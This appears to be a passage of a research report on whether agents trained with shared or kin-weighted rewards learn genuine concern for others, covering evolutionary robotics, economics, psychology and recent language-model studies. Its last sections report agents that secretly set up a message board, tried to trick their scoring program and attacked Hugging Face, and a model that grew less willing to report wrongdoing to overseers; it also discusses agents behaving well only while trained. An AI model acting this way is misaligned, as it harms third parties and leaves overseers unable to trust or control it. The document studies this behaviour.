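Those experiments varied who met whom. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, also varied whether selection acted on individual robots or on whole teams. Each team of ten robots searched an arena for tokens. A robot could push a small token to the target area alone, and earned 1 point for doing so. A large token took at least two robots to push, and earned every team member 1 point, including those that hadn't helped.

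The teams consisted either of ten clones or of ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, a robot's own points determined its chance of reproducing. Under team selection, the team's total did. Each combination ran 20 times for 300 generations, with these results:

| Team | Selection | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Individual | Best | Lower | Lower, preferring small tokens |
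| Unrelated | Team | Worst | Lower | Lower, preferring large tokens |
| Clones | Individual | In between | Higher | Higher, preferring large tokens |
| Clones | Team | In between | Higher | Higher, preferring large tokens |

When the arena held both large and small tokens, a robot that ignored the large ones could spend its time on small ones and still get a point whenever its teammates delivered a large one. Unrelated robots evolved to do this under individual selection. Under team selection, robots evolved to prefer large tokens instead, but their teams scored no better overall.

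Waibel and colleagues attribute the poor results of team selection among unrelated robots to inefficiency. A good robot in a bad team leaves fewer offspring than a bad robot in a good team. Shared team rewards create the same credit assignment problem in learning. When there were only small tokens and robots didn't need to cooperate, unrelated teams under team selection did worse than all the others.

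For clones, the level of selection made no significant difference in any task. Each robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its fitness, and all ten robots carried the same genes, so adding up their individual chances gave the same result as scoring the team.

The same reasoning applies to the shared reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest. All five players in an episode use one network, so the total return is five times the average individual return, and ranking networks by either would give the same order. The important factor seems to be that no player can have a different network from the others. Wang and colleagues didn't test separate networks selected by group return. The robot results suggest that this would favour cooperation, but slowly, because a selfish network could spread when grouped with cooperative ones.

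Unlike the apple-picking agents, the robots also had no reward. Their genes fixed their behaviour directly, and they learned nothing during their lives. These experiments are strong evidence about when selection favours help that disadvantages the helper, but they don't show that selection would produce such help by giving agents a reward for others' outcomes.

### Relatedness written into the reward

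Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put Hamilton's idea into the reward itself. Each agent has a string of "genes", and its reward is:

reward = own payoff + h × partner's payoff

Here h is the fraction of positions at which the two agents' strings match. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, cooperating changes the agent's reward by hb − c, whatever the partner does. So the agent does better by cooperating when h is greater than c/b.

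With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, h has to exceed one third. This is the same threshold as the sharing weight of 0.5 that Willis and colleagues found, discussed earlier in the report. Their prisoner's dilemma is this game with 1 point added to every payoff. At a sharing weight of 0.5, an agent's reward counts its own score at 0.75 and its partner's at 0.25, which is a third as much.

Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for every string of six genes with two variants each. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see anyone's genes, so each had to learn separately how to treat every other agent. After training with the added term, they cooperated with opponents above the threshold and defected against those below it, while agents trained without the term always defected.

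In another experiment, agents had to use the same strategy with every partner, but most of their partners came from their own community, whose members had identical genes. The added term again increased cooperation, and agents cooperated more when they had fewer contacts outside the community. The group reported both experiments in 2022 in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

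The designers fixed the genes and the formula in these experiments, so nothing evolved, and the results show that simple learners can find the action with the higher reward. Selection might not have produced the same reward, because h differs from Hamilton's relatedness. Waibel and colleagues explain that Hamilton's original derivation measures genetic similarity relative to the population average, so two randomly chosen individuals have a relatedness of 0. By contrast, two random strings of six two-variant genes match at about half their positions. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the formula would reward each agent for helping 41 of the 63 others, whereas selection with random partners would favour helping none.

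The formula allows relationships that team rewards can't express. Suppose A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, who share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that helping is worthwhile only between agents that share more than 50% of their genes, A has reason to cooperate with both, while B and C have reason to fight. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might learn to mediate, or might join one of them against the other. They plan to study such cases in a larger simulated world where agents reproduce and their genes mutate.

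### Preferences that survive selection

Economists have studied the same two loops mathematically, with preferences in place of reward functions. People act on their preferences, and the resulting material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would last if nobody could see anyone else's and people with the same preferences met more often than they would by chance.

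The answer is a preference with two parts:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given what both players do + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same as oneself

A person with κ = 0 is purely self-interested. A person with κ = 1 chooses whatever would be best for them if everyone in their position chose it. Alger and Weibull connect this to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could will everyone to follow. They call people with any mixture of the two motives *homo moralis*.

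Alger and Weibull prove, under fairly general conditions, that selection favours the mixture in which κ equals the degree of matching, σ. The degree of matching is the difference between a rare type's probability of meeting its own type and everyone else's probability of meeting that rare type, and it corresponds to r in Hamilton's rule. Selfishness is stable when σ is 0, and a preference that leads to different behaviour from *homo moralis* with κ = σ can lose out to newcomers.

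The reason is easiest to see by following a newcomer. Suppose almost everyone in a population does y, and a few newcomers do x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an ordinary member otherwise, so its average payoff is:

(1 − σ) × payoff from x against y + σ × payoff from x against x

This is the utility of a *homo moralis* with κ = σ. In a population of such people, everyone already chooses the behaviour that maximises it, so no newcomer can do better by behaving differently.

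This utility doesn't include the partner's payoff, but in the pair game that difference doesn't change the condition for helping. Helping raises the utility of a *homo moralis* by 3κ − 1 and that of an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of α by 3α − 1, so each helps when its weight is above one third.

The two come apart when the value of an action depends on what the partner does. Imagine a crate that takes two to lift. Lifting costs 1, and if both lift, each gains 3. Then imagine a heavy door that someone has to hold at a cost of 1 so that the other can go through and gain 3, while nobody gets through if both hold it. In each case, the partner is certain to do nothing to help. The table shows how acting, compared with doing nothing, changes the utility of an altruist with α = 0.5 and a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5:

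| Action | Altruist | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 1 so the partner gets 3 | +0.5, so helps | +0.5, so helps |
| Lift the crate alone | −1, so doesn't lift | +0.5, so lifts |
| Hold the door | +0.5, so holds it | −1, so doesn't hold it |

The *homo moralis* tries to lift the crate because lifting would be best if both did it, even though the crate won't move and the effort benefits nobody. It doesn't hold the door, because holding would be useless if both did it, and so its partner stays stuck. (If it could choose at random, it would hold the door one time in six.) The altruist does what helps the partner in both cases. So even where matching makes cooperation advantageous, selection need not favour concern for the other person.

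The result depends on preferences being private. If others can see what someone cares about, a preference can also benefit that person by changing how others treat them. Concern for a partner may then be beneficial because it attracts cooperation.

It also assumes that selection can choose from every possible preference. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, the reward networks received only the players' own rewards as input. This input didn't include what would happen if everyone acted alike, so selection could produce a reward for others' gains but not the universalising one.

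## Is cooperation under a shared reward only self-interest over a joint objective?

Agents that share a team reward learn to help each other when helping raises the score they all receive. Agents with quite different motives would earn the same reward, so the reward alone isn't enough to determine whether they are acting out of self-interest, with the team's score in place of a private one.

### When every agent has the same payoff

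The case for self-interest starts with some algebra. Let R be the team score, which every agent receives in full. A selfish agent wants R to be as high as possible. An altruist also cares about its teammates' average payoff, with a weight of λ. Because each teammate's payoff is R as well:

altruist's utility = R + λ × teammates' average payoff = (1 + λ)R

Multiplying R by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the two agents always make the same choices. Even a mildly spiteful agent, with λ = −0.5, chooses the same way, because any action that hurts its teammates also costs it more reward than it gains from their loss.

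In the parcel search described earlier, agent B could give up 2.5 points' worth of searching to free agent A. The table shows how the rescue changes B's utility if A then brings in 5 points or only 1:

| Agent B | λ | A brings in 5 points | A brings in 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly spiteful | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| Selfish | 0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Altruistic | 1 | +5 | −3 |

All three versions of B make the same choices and earn the same rewards throughout training, so the reward does not favour the altruist over the other two.

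There may also be no individual payoff for an altruist to care about. If the score is a win in a match, no part of it belongs to any one agent. If A gets stuck in the last episode after delivering its parcels, the game records no loss for A. "A's payoff" is then just another name for the team score, R, so an agent that values one values the other. Concern for A beyond that would require extra computation in B's network, which would not increase B's reward.

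The algebra is right, but it supports the selfish reading no more than the altruistic one, because the shared reward favours neither kind of agent. Which kind training produces must depend on other features, such as the network's starting state and which patterns are easiest to learn. Self-interest isn't obviously the simpler pattern, since an agent that aims at its own reward has to represent that reward somehow, and a stuck teammate may be much easier to see.

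A teammate without a separate payoff can still be stuck or free, and its door can be open or locked. Another agent could value these facts apart from the score, although being stuck in the corner of a grid probably doesn't matter to a program.

### Reward as an update

The egoistic reading also assumes that agents want what their designers reward them for. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward is not the optimization target, a claim that the post *Two notions of a goal* examines. The point is easiest to see in a policy-gradient method, whose basic update is:

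change in policy = learning rate × (return − baseline) × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The return only determines the size and direction of the update. The agent doesn't have to observe the return, and it can choose its actions without representing it.

Suppose B notices that A is stuck and frees it, and the team then scores well. Training strengthens whatever in B's network led to the rescue. That might be a plan for collecting more parcels or a simple response to seeing a stuck teammate. Training would strengthen a desire for reward only if B already had something like one and it contributed to the rescue.

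Selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If freeing a teammate always raises the score, an agent that wants its teammates free does as well as one that wants the score. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting many other things, such as sweet food and company.

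*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes success metrics, which measure an agent's performance, from target states, which the agent acts to bring about. After training ends, an agent stops learning from feedback but continues to act. People keep learning as they act, which may be why the two kinds of goal are easy to confuse. The team score is clearly a success metric for B, but it may or may not also be B's target.

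Turner's argument shows that an agent trained on the team score does not necessarily want the team score. But it gives no reason to expect B to care about its teammates, since B may have learned only to walk towards anything that is stuck.

### Agents that might want the reward itself

Some agents may nevertheless come to pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Turner thinks the conditions for this are too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful AI systems, while the writer Gwern argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The post asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms do.

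Planning agents can most clearly be said to aim at predicted reward, because they predict the reward from several courses of action and take the one with the highest prediction. The value-decomposition agents described earlier come close to doing this, because their choices maximise an estimate of the team's future score. But that estimate stops changing when training ends, so the agents would go on collecting parcels even if parcels then became worthless.

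Turner's argument is also weaker for language models. A small network starts out with no concept of reward, so early training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and it may already reason about what will score well.

Varied training might favour that kind of reasoning. Suppose a model trains equally often on 100 team tasks. A habit useful in only one of them can be strengthened in 1% of episodes, while working out what a task rewards and then doing it can be strengthened in all of them. *Physics of RL* formalises this intuition, which depends on learning in one task carrying over to the others. Some motives may also improve faster than others. A model that reasons explicitly about reward may try effective strategies it would otherwise miss, even if its early attempts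 are poor.

Concern for teammates is also a general motive, and training would strengthen it in every task where helping raises the shared reward. But agents with this motive get less reward in tasks where the team can raise its reward by harming a teammate in a way the reward doesn't count. The more of these tasks training includes, the more it favours agents that pursue the reward over agents that care about each other. The algebra for identical payoffs doesn't apply in these tasks, because the harmed teammate has an outcome separate from R.

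The dispute matters greatly for the idea of training powerful AI systems to be compassionate. A designer might train agents with different goals and abilities in games where each agent's reward includes the others' rewards. A critic could say that these agents still maximise their own reward functions, which happen to include the others' rewards. A sufficiently capable agent might create trillions of simple agents that are satisfied with whatever it does, so that their satisfaction outweighs everyone else's.

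The designer could answer that the agents needn't aim at their reward functions. They would instead act on rules of thumb that worked in training, such as not killing the other agents, just as people acquired some kindness without anyone aiming for it. This answers the claim that the training must fail, but rules of thumb don't cover every case. Many people who are kind to animals would still build a house over a nest of beetles. The designer could also include chances to betray the others and train the agents not to take them. That would stop working once the agents could recognise training and behave well only while it lasted.

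Systems with these different motives would behave differently when given new opportunities. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this argument about AI systems that exploit flaws in their tasks. A capable system that seeks reward would have an incentive to find inventive ways to get it, while a system with a bundle of narrower aims tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to produce competent new kinds of strategies. The post adds that motives may also change after training, through a system's own reflection or communication among many copies.

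Pursuing reward for its own sake is more plausible for language models that plan, know they are in training and practise many tasks than for the small networks in the parcel and apple games.

### Four motives that earn the same team reward

Besides the three motives introduced at the start of the report, which aim at the agent's own reward, the team score and the teammates' outcomes as such, an agent might have learned a role, or a habit of following instructions, that involves helping. The table gives each motive's prediction in four new situations, assuming that the agent understands what has changed and has no other motive:

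| Situation | Own reward | Team score | Teammates' outcomes | Role or habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score depends on helping | No reason to help | No reason to help | Helps | Helps if the situation looks familiar |
| The designer drops a partner from the reward | Stops helping it if helping costs reward | Stops too, unless it still aims at the old score | Keeps helping | Keeps helping unless its instructions change |
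| Sacrificing a teammate raises the score | Sacrifices it | Sacrifices it | Refuses, unless other teammates gain enough | Does whatever the role or instructions require |
| An outsider needs help | Helps only if paid | Helps only if the score rises | No reason to help, unless its concern extends to outsiders | Helps if the outsider resembles a teammate |

None of these situations reliably distinguishes an agent that aims at its own reward from one that aims at the team score. A private bonus would, like the payment for an own goal in the football example. If the bonus is large enough, only the agent that aims at its own reward takes it.

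Suppose B learned to maximize the number of parcels that it and A collect together. If the designer then stops counting A's parcels in the reward, B may go on helping A find them, either because it cares about A or because it still pursues the old joint score. To tell these motives apart, the designer could let A get stuck when no parcels are left. Freeing A would not raise the joint score, but B would still have a reason to do it if it cared about A.

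A sacrifice is also hard to interpret. An agent that cares equally about four teammates might sacrifice one to save the other three, and an agent that cares about no one might refuse because it never learned to sacrifice a teammate. An agent that ignores an outsider may still care about its teammates, just as many people love their families and do little for strangers.

Habits and roles are the hardest to rule out, because in familiar situations they can produce the same behavior as any of the other motives. With a language model, an experimenter can test for them by changing only the instructions. If the model stops helping when its teammates are called "opponents" in the prompt, its help probably depended on the label.

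### Whose desire, and a desire for what

Someone might object that all these agents are selfish, since even an agent that values its teammates' outcomes is satisfying a desire of its own. Psychological egoism, the corresponding view about people, holds that everyone ultimately aims only at their own good, so a person who helps a friend really wants the pleasure of helping or relief from guilt.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, argued against the view that all action is self-interested in sermons published in 1726. He distinguished who has a desire from what the desire is for. If I want my friend to recover, the desire is mine, but it is for my friend's recovery. If that desire is selfish just because it is mine, then every action is selfish, and the word no longer distinguishes some actions from others.

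Butler's distinction applies to trained agents. "The agent's own reward" may mean only the number used to update that agent's policy. That number can depend entirely on what happens to others, and the agent needn't aim at it. So an agent that learned from its own reward doesn't necessarily have a selfish motive.

Butler also argued that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on having wanted the thing itself. Eating is pleasant because of hunger, which is a desire for food, and helping a friend would bring no pleasure to someone who didn't care about the friend. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out, however, that even if the pleasure depends on a desire for food, a person might want food only as a means to pleasure. Butler's argument therefore shows that egoism isn't true by definition, but not that it is false.

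This second argument doesn't carry over to artificial agents, because reward, unlike pleasure in Butler's account, doesn't depend on a prior desire. A designer's formula rewards B for freeing A whether or not B wanted A to be free, and a newly initialised network gets reward before it has anything that resembles a desire.

### Batson's experiments

If egoism isn't true by definition, experiments can test it. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson looked for situations where selfish and altruistic goals would lead to different actions. People who see someone suffer may help because they care about the person or because watching is unpleasant. If they can easily leave, those who only want to stop watching should leave, while those who care should still help.

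In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 students watched a woman called Elaine receive what they believed were electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had to watch only two of the ten rounds if they didn't help, while others had to watch them all. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were similar to theirs, and told others that they were different. The percentages who offered to take the shocks were:

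| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

An easy exit made a large difference to the students who felt less empathy and hardly any to those who felt more. Batson's hypothesis predicted this, though each group had only 11 people. The experiment also doesn't rule out other selfish explanations, because leaving the room doesn't necessarily stop a person from thinking about Elaine or feeling guilty.

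Batson and others tested egoistic explanations of helping one at a time, including the desire to avoid guilt and the desire to improve one's own mood. But Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that empathy may lead people to see part of themselves in the other person, in which case helping isn't clearly selfish or selfless. Batson's experiments make the simpler forms of egoism much less plausible, but psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the experiments establish pure altruism.

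An experimenter can test trained agents the same way, by removing one benefit of helping at a time and observing whether the help continues. In some respects this is easier than testing people, because the experimenter can read the reward function and run the same agent repeatedly from the same starting point. But a trained agent, unlike Batson's students, may have been rewarded for helping over millions of episodes, so it could keep helping simply out of habit.

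### What should we do?

Some philosophers and economists argue that selfishness and altruism are not the only possibilities. Their main example is Hi-Lo, a game with a shared reward. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ.

High is hard to justify by ordinary strategic reasoning, even though it seems the obvious choice. Each player should choose High if the other will choose High, and Low if the other will choose Low. Since this is true of both players, neither can work out what to choose without first assuming what the other will choose.

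Altruism doesn't help, because a player who adds both payoffs together faces totals of 20, 2 and 0 instead of 10, 1 and 0, and has the same problem. Changing the sharing weight doesn't help either, because the two players' scores are always equal.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning to explain what people do in such games. A team reasoner asks, "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the team (High and High), and does its own part. Bacharach emphasised how people come to think of themselves as members of a group, which he saw as a change in framing. In Sugden's account, it matters that members have reason to expect the others to do their parts too.

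Team reasoning concerns who is choosing, not whose payoff counts, so it is neither selfish nor altruistic. A climber who holds the rope because "we" are going up need not be calculating a private benefit or making a sacrifice for a companion. A shared team reward could in principle produce an agent that thinks this way, and "self-interest over a joint objective" would describe it poorly. But such an agent wouldn't necessarily care about its teammates for their own sake, since team reasoning supports leaving one of them behind if that is part of the best plan for the team.

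An agent can also learn to choose High without reasoning about "us". Against a partner that chooses at random, High earns 5 points on average and Low earns 0.5, so two simple learners that start by choosing at random will usually both learn to choose High. In value decomposition, the agents' choices fit together because the designer's program trained their networks jointly, and any reasoning about what the team should do is the designer's.

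A team of language models can discuss the question. A model writing "we should split up" is some evidence of team reasoning, but it might only have learned that such messages come before high scores.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Batson changed what people could gain by not helping. Another approach is to change whom an agent works with. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. They assume that each agent acts on a weighted sum like those described earlier, where λ is again the weight on others:

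agent's reward = own private reward + λ × average of the others' private rewards

In a group of n agents, when every λ is n − 1, each agent gives every other agent's reward the same weight as its own, so they all have the same reward. In a team of five, this happens when every λ is 4.

Watching one group may not reveal λ. Suppose A keeps passing onions to B, whose private reward comes from cooking soup. A may give weight to B's results, or may simply have a private reward for handling onions. Suppose A is then paired with C, whose private reward comes from delivering meals. If A keeps handling onions, it probably has a private reward for doing so. If A starts to clear the way for C's deliveries, it probably gives weight to its partner's results.

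Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups can be enough to determine every λ exactly, and the private rewards except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, provided the partners affect the course of the game in sufficiently different ways in the two groups. This requires only one more agent than the game has players. In a two-player game, for example, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them.

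The researchers tested their methods on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. They scaled the error in the estimated λ so that random guessing would score 1. With the same total amount of data, their main method had an error of 0.352 when it observed one group and 0.024 when it observed all four possible groups of three. A second method did nearly as well with one group as with four, at 0.059 and 0.040. It had an advantage because it assumed exactly the kind of slightly random play the simulated agents used. It was much less reliable in four-player games.

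An experiment in a simulated kitchen showed what can go wrong when these estimates are poor. Three chefs worked in pairs, and each was either selfish or slightly spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the chefs' behaviour to estimate what each one privately wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they could set. With estimates from all three pairs, a higher λ led to better results for the remaining chef. With estimates from an older method that observed only one pair, raising λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the AI partner was trying to satisfy wants that the chef didn't have.

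The method assumes that agents know each other's private rewards, have the same λ towards everyone, have private rewards that depend only on the state of the game and their own actions, and act nearly as well as possible given their rewards. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for the agents in this report. An agent that cares only about its teammates has a different λ for outsiders, and an agent acting out of habit may play far from its best response to a new partner. The simulated agents in the experiments followed the assumed formula, so the results show that the method can recover λ when the formula is true, but not that the formula describes real agents or people.

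A purely shared reward causes a further problem because payoffs are again identical, which makes concern for others indistinguishable from self-interest. If every agent's private reward is the team score R, agents with λ = 1 act on R + R = 2R, and so do selfish agents whose private reward is 2R. Regrouping the agents doesn't separate the two cases, since every possible partner has the same goal. To measure an agent's concern for others, an experimenter has to give it partners with different goals.

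Even an accurate λ describes only the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. If a designer gives B a share of whatever reward A receives, B will help A get what A wants, and will do the same for any other partner on the same terms. The method would assign B a positive λ whether B cared about its partners or only about its share. To distinguish these motives, the experimenter would have to stop giving B the share and see whether it still helped.

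## How do team-trained agents behave when the shared reward is gone?

Agents trained on a shared reward keep what they learned after training ends, but cooperating no longer earns them that reward. Whether they still cooperate is therefore evidence of what they learned. The most detailed evidence so far comes from one research model and one serious incident, and in both cases it is hard to tell how much the shared reward contributed.

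In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation of agents that shared one reward. They then had it play games in which each agent could lose individually by cooperating.

### One reward for up to nine agents

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst. All agents use the same parameters, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen and done during the task. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of a teammate's work.

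Training adds up the rewards of all the agents in an organisation. In most tasks, it compares these totals across 16 attempts and gives all the text in an attempt the same credit, much as Jha and colleagues did with their teams of small models.

Some of the pressure to work as a team came from other parts of the design. Zarov and colleagues set a time limit so that an organisation could earn more by dividing the work. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than allowed. About 90% of the text used in training came from teams, and the rest from agents working alone.

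The model improved even with this crude way of assigning credit. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks it hadn't trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. At the end of training, a team with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16. The same arrangement lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, on 12 of the 16. But much of Avalon's advantage came from the extra text that a team produces. A single agent allowed to write as much recovered about four fifths of the gain.

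### More offers of help

Inside the organisations, agents paid more attention to each other as training went on. In attempts with at least two specialists, Zarov and colleagues measured how often a specialist's reasoning included a plan or offer to help a teammate. This rose from 10% of attempts to about 60%.

Late offers of help were often more specific. In a task about betting on American football, one specialist looked in the shared files for a model that a teammate was supposed to be building. When it found nothing, it asked how the work was going and offered to help. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%.

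These figures count plans and offers, which may not have led to useful help. Attempts also became longer, giving agents more time to make an offer. If the chance of an offer per hour had stayed constant and every attempt had used all its time, going from two hours to five would have raised the share from 10% to only about 23%, so something else must explain most of the rise.

The shared reward is an obvious candidate, but it would have reinforced an agent's offers equally whether the agent made them to raise the score or to help its teammate.

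### Games without a team score

Zarov and colleagues saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in training. They tested them in games that weren't part of the training:

| Measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods without punishment: share contributed | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods with punishment: share contributed | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
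| Stag hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | Steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| Two teams: share of tokens spent against the other team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Self-sacrifice: unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03–0.30 from step 150 | 0.20 |

In the public goods game, a social dilemma, each player decides how many of its tokens to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. When the game included a punishment stage, Avalon's agents contributed nearly all their tokens at every checkpoint.

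Without punishment, contributions fell steeply between steps 100 and 200 but did not differ significantly between steps 50 and 200, so the trend depends on the starting checkpoint. Later checkpoints still started generously, but by the final round they often gave nothing, as self-interested players would. Nobody contributed in that round in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23% at step 100.

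An agent that wanted to maximize its group's total, or one that valued every player's tokens equally, would have contributed everything with or without punishment. The large gap between the two versions of the game suggests that neither motive fully controlled the model's choices. But it doesn't prove that the agents were selfish, because an agent willing to contribute only if others do would also give more when punishment made the others reliable.

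In the stag hunt, each of eight agents can hunt hare, which guarantees it 4 tokens, or stag, which yields more but only if at least six agents choose it. Everyone does best if they all hunt stag, and no agent gains by letting the others down, so cooperation depends more on trust than on resisting temptation. The groups succeeded in an average of 2.97 out of three rounds at first, but only 1.47 by the end.

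About half of the rounds succeeded, compared with the roughly 24% expected if each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time. Some groups must therefore have largely settled on stag while others moved towards hare. In one game, half the agents chose stag in the first round and the hunt failed. One agent then reasoned that hare was "the safe play" and would bring its own total to 8 tokens.

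An agent that cares about the others may still choose hare, because if it expects fewer than five of them to choose stag, choosing stag too wouldn't help anyone. But an agent that asked what "we" should do, as team reasoners do in Hi-Lo, would have a reason to choose stag. Training on a team reward evidently didn't make the model more likely to act on such reasoning.

In another game, agents on two teams divided their tokens among themselves, their own team, a common pool that benefited all eight agents, and action against the other team. They became much less hostile during training but no more generous to outsiders, and the common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens. The share they kept for themselves rose from 20% at step 50 to between 47% and 58% later, and they also gave more to their own team.

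The self-sacrifice test described a crew of eight running out of air. Two had to leave and almost certainly die for the other six to survive. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At step 50, more than two often left, so the later fall in deaths probably reflects better coordination rather than less willingness to die for the others.

At step 200, the crew ran out of air in 2 of 30 runs. Most of the agents chosen by lottery declined to leave, and nobody took their place. One had said it was happy to leave if the group thought it should, but it was still aboard on the last day. Two failures are too few to establish a trend. It is also unclear what the earlier sacrifices show about motive, because dying in a story may not matter to a language model.

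In a fishing game, the agents stayed close to the sustainable quota at every checkpoint, and the fish stock never collapsed. In separate safety tests, they almost always refused to take part in wrongdoing, but in two of three scenarios they became much less likely to report it to human overseers.

### Did the shared reward cause the changes?

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. In their account, agents kept cooperating when others could enforce it or when it paid off during the game, but cooperated less when they had to rely on trust. They don't think the model simply became more selfish. In the stag hunt, 30% of agents used explicitly self-interested language at step 50, compared with 18–25% near the end of training, though this difference wasn't significant.

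The stag hunt supports this interpretation best. The public goods game supports it only if step 100 is the starting point. The self-sacrifice test fits less well, since an agent that leaves gets nothing, yet the crew found enough volunteers in nearly every run. The language measure is fairly weak evidence against selfishness, because the agent that chose hare to bring its total to 8 talked about safety while counting its own tokens.

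A more basic problem with crediting any of these changes to the shared reward is that Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train a matching model on the same tasks with single agents. Nemotron 3 Super is the closest thing to a control, but its training differed in many other ways, and they used it only for the benchmarks. For the games, they compared only Avalon's own checkpoints, starting at step 50, a quarter of the way through training, so those comparisons miss any earlier changes.

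Other parts of the training could have made the model more cautious. In some long tasks, such as those about building wealth, Zarov and colleagues used a training objective designed to make agents avoid risk. A model that learned to avoid risk might well prefer a guaranteed hare to an uncertain stag. Each agent's reasoning also grew from 700 words to about 1,100 by the end, which gave it more opportunity to consider what could go wrong.

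The shared reward might have kept cooperation from falling further. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on individual reward all became greedy, and training on Avalon with individual rewards might have had the same effect. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the shared reward weakened trust in the stag hunt, preserved some of it, or had no effect.

The games are also weak evidence of how the model would treat unfamiliar agents, since the players in each game appear to have been copies of the same checkpoint. In the bargaining game discussed earlier, agents trained on summed reward cooperated well with each other but were exploited by greedy partners.

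### Agents that gave up their own scores

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from much more capable agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, which METR estimates accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

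Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program. Sometimes an agent could get useful information only by risking its own score. METR calls these attempts "self-risking experiments" and found that the group's progress often depended on them.

An agent normally shut down once it submitted its work, before it could learn anything about how the scoring worked. Several agents that were running out of time arranged for information to reach the message board after they shut down. This couldn't help them, and a mistake could make them fail, but one of them reasoned that it would be altruistic.

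In another case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently. It announced the test on the board but never reported back, and its record ends right after the attempt. The other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned each other not to repeat the test.

An agent with a lot of time left was more reluctant to take part in an experiment that would end its run. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

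That reasoning helps explain why many agents were willing to volunteer. They had worked out the answers to their tasks by a shortcut, believed that the scoring program would disqualify them for it, and described themselves as "poisoned". But OpenAI was not using such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer. Some volunteers therefore gave up a score they could have had, though they believed they were giving up almost nothing.

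Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that sacrificing its run would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the agent gives up 0.02 of a pass and the others gain one whole pass between them. It would make this trade if it gave each of the others' results just over 2% of the weight it gave its own. A sacrifice like this may therefore show some concern for others, but not necessarily much.

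Some of the cooperation doesn't fit this pattern. One agent that had already found its own answer without the shortcut told the others that their shortcut gave the same result. Other agents passed on their notes as their runs ended. METR did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks, though agents did prefer work that would also help them.

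Hope of repayment can't explain why an agent arranged to give help after its own shutdown, but the agent might have wanted to repay earlier help or keep a promise. One agent agreed to a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to honour its commitment, arguing that the information would save hundreds of agents. The first agent's gut feeling was against the experiment, but it decided to go ahead, citing "continuity and fairness". METR could not confirm that it went through with it.

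Joining the attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of altruism, because most agents hoped to benefit from it themselves. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
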